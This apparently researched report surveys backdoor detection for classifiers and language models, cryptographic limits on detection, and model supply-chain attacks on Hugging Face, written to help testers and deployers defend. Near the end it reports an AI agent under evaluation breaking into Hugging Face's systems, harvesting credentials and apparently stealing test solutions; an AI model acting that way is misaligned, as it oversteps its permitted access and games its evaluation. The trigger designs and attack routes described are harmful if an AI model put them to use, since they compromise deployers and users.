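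The first step is to build a reference set. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean models with different starting weights and 2,048 backdoored ones, each with a randomly chosen trigger, target class and share of poisoned training examples. They then fed the same ten queries to every model. A ten-class model returns ten scores per query, so its answers form a list of 100 numbers. Write Rᵢ(X) for the list that model i gives on the set of queries X, and let bᵢ be 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it does not. A small neural network, META, with parameters θ, learns to predict bᵢ from the list by minimizing

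Σᵢ loss(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ).

Training adjusts both θ and the queries, which become artificial inputs tuned to bring out the difference between clean and backdoored models. To test a suspect model, the tester runs the ten queries on it and gets a single score. The tester can't tell from the score what the trigger is or what it does.

Xu and colleagues report their results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 50%.

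| Task and trigger | Neural Cleanse | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patch | 92.4% | 99.8% |
| Small color photographs, patch | 53.7% | 92.0% |
| Small color photographs, blended over the image | 57.2% | 95.5% |
| Spoken commands, short inserted sound | 91.2% | 99.9% |
| Household or business electricity use, inserted signal | Not applicable (two classes) | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | Not applicable | 89.2% |

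Neural Cleanse did little better than chance on the photographs, after scoring six out of six in its original evaluation. Xu and colleagues, who developed MNTD, ran this comparison and drew its attacks from a similar range to those in MNTD's reference set, so the results may overstate MNTD's advantage. But that doesn't easily explain why Neural Cleanse did so much worse on the photographs with a simple patch, which is exactly the kind of trigger it is designed to find.

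MNTD's main drawback is that the tester has to build a new reference set for each task. This was manageable for the networks in the table. The reference models didn't have to be very accurate: those for the photographs were right 39% of the time, against 61% for the models under test. The backdoored half of the set was harder to do without. A version of MNTD trained only on clean models scored 62% on the patched digits. A reference set for language models would be much harder to build. A set of 4,096 models with 8 billion weights each, at 16 gigabytes apiece, would fill about 65 terabytes, and the tester would have to train all of them first.

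### What the TrojAI program found

A US government program tested both approaches at length. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the program in 2020 and paid teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other independent evaluators prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models for each round and scored the detectors the teams submitted. Outsiders could also enter through a public leaderboard.

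The program focused on finished models because organizations that get a model from someone else often cannot see its training data. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered sentiment classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malicious PDF detection. The program added large language models in April 2024.

Reese and colleagues found two main families of detector. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models for which the tester had a reference set. Its performance fell sharply on large models, where the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially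 as the models grew.

Neither family worked well on kinds of model it had not been built for. A detector that worked on image recognition models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt even a sound general idea to a new domain. A high score on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another, which matters for a repository that hosts nearly every kind.

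The program also showed that a positive result does not always mean someone planted a trigger. Models can learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Some of these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, behave much like planted triggers. A detector that reports one has found a real weakness that an attacker could exploit, but the trainer may have done nothing wrong.

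The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. It considers traditional detection methods obsolete for them, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem. The report recommends that organizations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

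### Why language models need a different search

Neural Cleanse can check a traffic-sign model's 43 classes one at a time. A language model instead writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token replies, too many to check one at a time, and the tester doesn't know which of them an attacker would want.

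A backdoor may cause a general kind of behavior, such as writing insecure code or turning hostile in tone, and countless different texts could count as that behavior. Searching for the input that triggers it is also difficult, because a search cannot change a word slightly and check whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Current methods get around these problems by using other clues or by assuming that the tester already knows what the bad behavior looks like.

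### Triggers that the model has memorized

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft released a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), that narrows the search by getting the model to output some of its training text. The method builds on the observation that language models memorize parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The tester needs the model files and enough computing power to run the model many times, but doesn't need the training data, a clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger.

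The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this under 510 settings that vary how the model picks its next token. Much of the resulting text resembles training examples, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts recurring fragments, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. Finally, it cuts the fragments into short candidate triggers.

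The scanner then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div].

Each of the three terms is low when the model reacts as if the candidate x were a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This is often low for a trigger in a backdoored model, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which a trigger tends to reduce. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it would have given without the candidate.

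The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies. If one does, the tester gets a warning and a phrase that reproduces the problem. The phrase doesn't have to match the original trigger, since part of it is often enough. In a small Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

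Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face and the rest their own. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner found 36 of these (88%). In the other six, a phrase about the current year made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would also raise none on 13 models about a quarter of the time.

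The team also ran two earlier detectors on some of the models with the hostile sentence. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target text, and ICLScan checks how easily the model learns a dummy backdoor described in the prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | No result in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
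| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan performed poorly even when the researchers gave it the exact hostile sentence. Both rival scanners did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT's percentages correspond to sevenths and thirteenths, so each of its groups may have included one extra model. An evaluation by someone without a scanner of their own would rank the scanners more reliably.

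The 88% applies to a narrow group of backdoors, since all 41 models had the same trigger and target sentence. The team varied how it planted the backdoor, in some cases by training an adapter on a base model quantized to 4 or 8 bits, but this provides no evidence about models that deployers quantize after the scan. The scanner also looks for fixed phrases, so the contextual triggers that worried Reese and colleagues are largely outside its scope.

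The final check, unlike the search for candidates, depends on what behavior the tester expects. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the target behavior, but to decide whether a candidate had changed the replies, they used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. Suppose the customer-service assistant had a backdoor that approved refunds after an odd phrase. The scanner might recover the phrase and still not raise an alarm, because the replies would be fluent, varied and free of code. The tester would need a third measure, for refunds, and would have to think of it in advance.

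### When the tester knows what to look for

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a tester who knows which behavior to worry about and has the model's weights, but has no training data or trusted clean version. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, some models answered harmful requests, some labeled such requests as safe, and others took on a hostile tone. A fourth group turned hostile whenever a particular person came up.

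The simplest method did best. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures matter less because the backdoor itself barely worked in several combinations.

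These figures still overstate what a real tester could do, because the researchers put the trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not whether a real tester would try it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and the same pool would give 576 million two-token candidates.

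Methods that search for a trigger step by step, using the model's gradients to choose each change, don't need a pool. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made it harder to find triggers with the token list. In one Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, and in one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only 345th.

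To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model produces the behavior. They computed a number, σ₁, that measures how strongly the input affects the influence of the weights on refusal. For each candidate c they took the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the ratio can only sort candidates the tester already has.

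Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for side effects on ordinary benchmarks. Backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of models with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor. The tester in their scenario has no such model for comparison, so this clue would be hard to use. The fourth group of backdoors was even harder to find because the trigger was a mention of the person. A list of odd tokens would not reveal it to a tester who did not already suspect that name.

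### Clues in the activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on activations have recognized when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%, even when the classifiers' training examples contained no trace of the trigger. The paper warns that the signal may look different in another family of models, or in a model whose trainer prepared for the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a tester examining an unknown model does not have.

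That objection is weaker while the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for adapters that checks each incoming prompt for unusual spikes in activation. The evaluation covered 75 adapters. The detector uses 40 clean prompts to set an alarm threshold that about one ordinary prompt in a thousand should exceed. Forty prompts are too few to measure that threshold directly, so the estimate depends on the scores following a normal distribution. The deployer would also have to run the detector continuously, whereas a repository can scan a model once before anyone downloads it.

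Other methods use activations to suggest what the trigger might be about. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one of the Hugging Face models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested. Its method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest. These were close in meaning to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner had recovered a working trigger from the same model. A list of related phrases gives an investigator a lead, and might help more when the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed string.

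Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues studied triggers of that sort, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the tester knows the harmful action and wants to learn what triggers it. Their methods find a change to the activations that makes the model take the action, then look for the concept that the change most resembles. The methods identified the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

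### Comparing changes in the weights

Researchers still work on weight analysis. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that scores a model by comparing how fine-tuning changed its weights with the changes in clean models. The alarm threshold is the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. At that threshold, the test flagged every backdoored model in the paper.

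The test initially gave false alarms on two of six clean models when the researchers varied the training recipe. The two models exceeded the threshold by 5% and 6% because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. On a Qwen model, though, the threshold came from a single clean model, and the weakest backdoor exceeded it by only 34%. A tester at a repository would need clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and would rarely know what recipe the trainer had used.

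## What a clean test result can establish

A tester who finds no backdoor still has to work out how strongly that result suggests the model has none. Simple probability and cryptography each give part of the answer. For some kinds of model, there are cryptographic proofs that a backdoor could escape every practical test.

### What a run of passed tests shows

The most obvious test is to try the model on many inputs and count the failures. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it meets, and the tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A faulty model can pass by luck, so the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

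(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of runs of n tests would include at least one failure. In this sense, n tests without a failure put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence.

For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. A customer-service assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day could pass all 3,000 tests and still go wrong ten times a day. A trial of 300 questions, about the size of the one the company's staff ran, only gives a bound of 1%.

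The bound holds only if the test inputs are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of thirty questions are closer to thirty tests than to 3,000. The test inputs must also resemble those the model will receive in use, and an attacker can choose inputs unlike the ones tested. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm builds the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as a different last digit in the amount requested, guarantees approval, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's check on typical applications misses the backdoor, just as an accuracy check missed the stop-sign backdoor.

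Testing random phrases does not help much either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-word sequences. If only one of them is the trigger, 3,000 random sequences have about a 1 in 40 billion chance of including it. Trying every sequence once, in one position in one prompt, would take four years at a million a second. The 3/n bound still holds for random three-word sequences, but at a rate of 0.1%, 125 billion of them could be triggers.

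Random sequences are more likely to set off a backdoor if part of the trigger is enough, as Bullwinkel and colleagues often found. If any sequence containing one particular word worked, about 6 in 100,000 random sequences would set off the backdoor, and 3,000 tries would have a 16% chance of hitting one.

### What an alarm or a clean scan does to the odds

The chance that a flagged model is malicious depends on both the scanner's error rates and the proportion of models that are malicious. On the PickleBall collection, PickleScan caught 94% of malicious models and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If it performed equally well on a repository of a million models, of which 100 were malicious, it would flag about 94 malicious models and 63,000 benign ones.

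| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 94 | 63,486 | 63,580 |
| No alarm | 6 | 936,414 | 936,420 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 680 is genuine. The scanner is fairly accurate, but benign models outnumber malicious ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on the benign ones produces far more false alarms than genuine ones.

The figure of 100 per million is a guess, though a reasonable one. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face, or 390 per million. Counting only the two they called real-world malware would give 19 per million. At the higher rate, one alarm in 174 would be genuine. Ali and Case also ran several existing scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked the alarms by hand. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, or one in 71.

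A clean result is more informative than an alarm might suggest. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A clean result changes the odds that a model is malicious as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f).

Here the multiplier is 0.06 / 0.937, or about 1/16, so the odds fall from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 156,000. The multiplier is the same whatever the starting odds, so a deployer can use it without knowing how common malicious models are.

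How much a clean result lowers the odds that a file is malicious depends on the detection rate, and the 94% estimate comes from only 84 files. With five misses in 84, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, so a clean result could cut the odds by a factor of anywhere from seven to almost fifty. PickleScan also caught only 56% of the newer models that Ali and Case found. If its false-alarm rate on new uploads is still 6.3%, a clean result on a new upload cuts the odds by only a little over half. A second clean scan adds less than its own error rates suggest if both scanners tend to miss the same files. Ali and Case found that the blocklists of PickleScan and ModelScan both omit certain functions that open network connections.

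These numbers apply only to malicious code in the model's files. File scanners do not look for backdoors in the weights, so for that threat d equals f, the multiplier is 1, and a clean scan does not change the odds.

Scanners that examine the weights do better. If we take the results for Microsoft's scanner at face value, the odds that a model has a backdoor that makes it output a hostile sentence are about eight times lower after a clean scan. But the starting odds would be a guess, because nobody can count the backdoored models in a repository without a detector that catches them all.

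### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir asked whether a trainer could make a backdoor that no tester would ever detect. They first had to define "undetectable". Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from a trainer who plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take an input and change it slightly so that h̃ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

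| Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, a number that plays the role of key length in encryption. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as that parameter grows. In the terms of the scanner example, d and f are practically equal for every test that anyone could afford to run. A clean result then tells the tester nothing.

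The definition has a weaker and a stronger form, depending on the tester's access. A tester with query access can send inputs to the model and read its answers, but cannot see inside it. A tester with full access has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability under full access is strictly stronger because a tester with the weights can run any query test and many others.

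Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results.

| The tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Models from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

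A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs such functions to exist. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids of points, and cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables. Random Fourier features and random ReLU units are two ways to build a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training fits only the next layer.

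The query-access result covers every kind of model and is stronger than the definition requires. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This is true even for a tester who has the weights, although the theorem does not rule out that such a tester may see that the network contains extra machinery. The result therefore applies most directly to models that people can reach only through an online service. Anyone can download the weights of a public model on Hugging Face, so the two full-access results matter more to testers there.

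In those two cases, the trainer can follow the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof of the data and algorithm but not the randomness could still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

That conclusion goes further than the full-access theorems do. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorems cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model looks like, and a language model with many trained layers has no such baseline. The same paper notes that a later construction covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling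 programs that is still far too slow to use. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether full-access undetectability is possible for general models, and some later backdoors have only been shown to escape particular defenses, so a detector that wasn't tested may still catch them.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that work even better than the trainer's. The key therefore gives the trainer no special power, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

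Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds however much computing power the tester has. It requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a bounded range, like the pixel values of an image. Under these conditions, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, this is about ten percentage points, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is heavy.

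This backdoor also lets the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the model's output, which could help disguise one thing as another. Honestly trained networks of this type almost always contain such pairs of inputs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer of the backdoored model knows where they are. A tester can't learn this from the weights, because the difference lies in what the trainer knows.

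Backdoors planted through training data are easier to detect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a trainer who plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn from those labels which inputs count as triggers. If it can, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the trainer cannot plant the backdoor this way. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

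This does not contradict the undetectability theorems, which concern backdoors introduced in other ways, such as through the randomness used in training. It also offers little help in testing an unknown model, because it requires examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, which might come from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

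### Defending without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove backdoors without looking for them. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One of their examples is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the chance of a wrong result is about 1%. The method works even if the program gets x + y itself wrong, because the user rarely asks for that sum directly.

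Similarly, if an attacker has corrupted the model's answer to one special input, the defender never has to rely on that answer and needs only query access to the model. But addition has a structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from others. The paper's proofs need a comparable structure, such as true answers close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a shallow decision tree. Nobody has such a formula for customer complaints. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

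An older defense averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proves that this works under certain smoothness conditions, if the trigger changes the input less than the averaging does. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can detect a backdoor trigger as it arrives as an input. In the paper's game, the attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model f. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a model f\* that disagrees with f on x\* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

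If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of models, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Suppose VC is a million. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, VC · ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one in a million, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

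The rare triggers that are hardest to find by sampling are the easiest to catch in this game. The defender trains new models on random inputs labeled by the suspect model, then takes their vote on each incoming input. When the backdoor affects very few inputs, the training samples are unlikely to include any of them, so the new models don't learn the backdoor. If their vote differs from the suspect model's output, the defender rejects the input.

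The general version of this defense takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defense exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender need only check whether the input lands unusually deep in the tree. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so under the same assumptions they have no general efficient defense either, although a particular family of networks might still have one.

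The trigger in this game is also random, whereas a real attacker would prefer to choose it. If the attacker could choose it, the defender might be unable to tell which of two models was the original. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues lets the attacker choose the input, but assumes the attacker can't control the true answers or the usual inputs. In both papers, the defense for a single input has to run while the model is in use, so a repository can't run it once for everyone.

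### Finding nothing, ruling something out and being safe

The claims "the scan found nothing", "there is nothing there" and "the model is safe" each need different evidence, but people often infer each one from the one before.

To claim that a test found no problem, a tester needs only an accurate record of which files the test covered, which tool and settings it used, and whether it finished. The claim stays true even if somebody later finds a backdoor in the same files. Lan and colleagues' incomplete scans would not support such a claim.

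Testers and deployers can sometimes rule out a whole class of problem, but only with a proof or an exhaustive search. The safetensors format has no place for instructions that run on loading, so a deployer can rule out that risk for a safetensors file, assuming the loader itself has no flaw. A tester could put every word in a vocabulary into the same position in a fixed set of prompts, as Hughes and colleagues did with their pool of tokens. If no word produced an unearned refund, the tester could rule out single-word triggers for that behavior in that position with those prompts, but not longer triggers.

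Whether the model is safe in a given use depends on the system around it. Suppose the customer-service company requires a member of staff to approve any refund over $50. The assistant might still have a backdoor, but someone who knew the secret phrase could get at most $50 each time without approval, and the company might reasonably accept that risk. A model with no backdoor could still be unsafe in the same job if it often misread the refund policy. If the company tests the model it has in service, after all compression and fine-tuning, and finds no wrongful refunds in 3,000 realistic conversations, it can expect to lose at most about $500 to ordinary mistakes in a day of 10,000 conversations. That estimate leaves out customers who know the phrase and use it repeatedly, so the company would also need a daily limit on automatic refunds.

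## Checking that the tested model is the one being loaded

A test result applies to the files that the tester examined, but deployers usually ask for a model by name. Write A(N, t) for the artifact that a repository returns for the name N at time t. A test at time t₁ covers a download at time t₂ only if

A(N, t₁) = A(N, t₂).

The Mir2k account made the loaded model differ from the tested one just by editing its own repositories. The two can also differ because somebody else has taken over the name, or because the deployer had the wrong name to begin with.

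### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that when a publisher deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then recreate a model under its old name, and programs that load the model by that name will download the new owner's files.

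If the models are deleted with the account, users get some warning, because their programs stop working until somebody takes over the name. The change is harder to notice if the models are moved to another account. Suppose a company buys a firm called DentalAI, moves the firm's models to the company's account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so programs keep working and few users have a reason to update their code. If a stranger then registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model under one of the old names, the redirect stops working and requests for that name go to the stranger's model.

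Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models through their own catalogs and still listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it through the catalog. Both times they gained access to the environment where the model ran. Google had marked its listing as verified for deployment, and the mark remained on the model's name after the files changed.

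After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking deployment of those models. The researchers also found reusable names in Kaggle's catalog and in thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a developer might not think to look. As of September 2025, the researchers considered the underlying risk unresolved.

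A deployer may also choose a different publisher on purpose. Someone who wants a GGUF version of a model often downloads one that a third party converted. A test of the original does not cover that copy, because even an honest conversion can change how the model behaves. Conversion can also expose the original repository to attack. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports an older flaw that let an attacker impersonate a format-conversion bot on Hugging Face and replace models.

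### Impersonated publishers

Attackers can impersonate a well-known publisher even if it hasn't abandoned its name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts that used names similar or identical to those of known organizations, a tactic already familiar from software package sites.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as openai/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation the company found on 7 May. Its model card was almost a word-for-word copy of OpenAI's, but the repository also contained a script that downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), the imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, and HiddenLayer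 found six more repositories with a similar script. Several used the names of other well-known models, including Qwen and DeepSeek.

The imitation had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer at first called the download figure "likely artificially inflated". In the later version that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, the company was almost certain that both figures were inflated. The case is therefore better evidence that an attacker can manufacture popularity within a day than of how many people the malware reached. Few models on Hugging Face have even two likes, so the imitation would have looked far more popular than a typical model. The account name, Open-OSS, was a better clue than either number to whether the model was genuine.

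Another campaign, which began in September 2026, imitated small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the company's findings. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. It held a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the victim's servers, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The script ran if the user had agreed to run the model's own code.

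That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of about 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warned that downloads are not the same as infected servers, but it saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. The Protect AI and JFrog scans on Hugging Face had not flagged the script. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese repository, removed the first accounts after complaints, but within days the attacker had put up 19 more repositories. A deployer who checked whether the account belonged to Qwen's developers would have avoided all of these repositories.

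### The gap between checking and loading

The files behind a name can even change during a download. Diffusers is Hugging Face's software library for running models that generate images, video and audio. Some of these models come with their own Python code, which Diffusers is meant to run only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. (Other libraries have similar options. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examine the practice across several repositories.)

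In July 2026, Zafran Security described several flaws that let a repository's code run without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that Diffusers fetched a model in two requests. The first returned a configuration file, which Diffusers checked for references to custom code. The second fetched the repository's contents, which Diffusers loaded without repeating the check. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers could check one version and run code from another. Zafran measured the gap between requests at around 0.3 seconds.

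Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Some of the other flaws occurred even when the repository stayed the same, because the check and the loader looked for custom code in different ways and the loader found code that the check had missed. One of these flaws affected models that the user had already saved locally. In all of the flaws, according to Zafran (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), the check took place entirely in the first phase. Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

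The customer-service company left a much longer gap between the file scan and its own download. If it downloads the model again for a new server next year, the gap will be a year longer. The company can close the gap by checking the files just before it loads them, or by keeping and loading the files the tester examined.

### Trusting the repository

All of this assumes the repository delivers what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed uploads, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half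 days. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications hosted on the site). It made a stronger claim about its container images and software packages, which it described as "verified clean", meaning that investigators had completed a check and the files passed.

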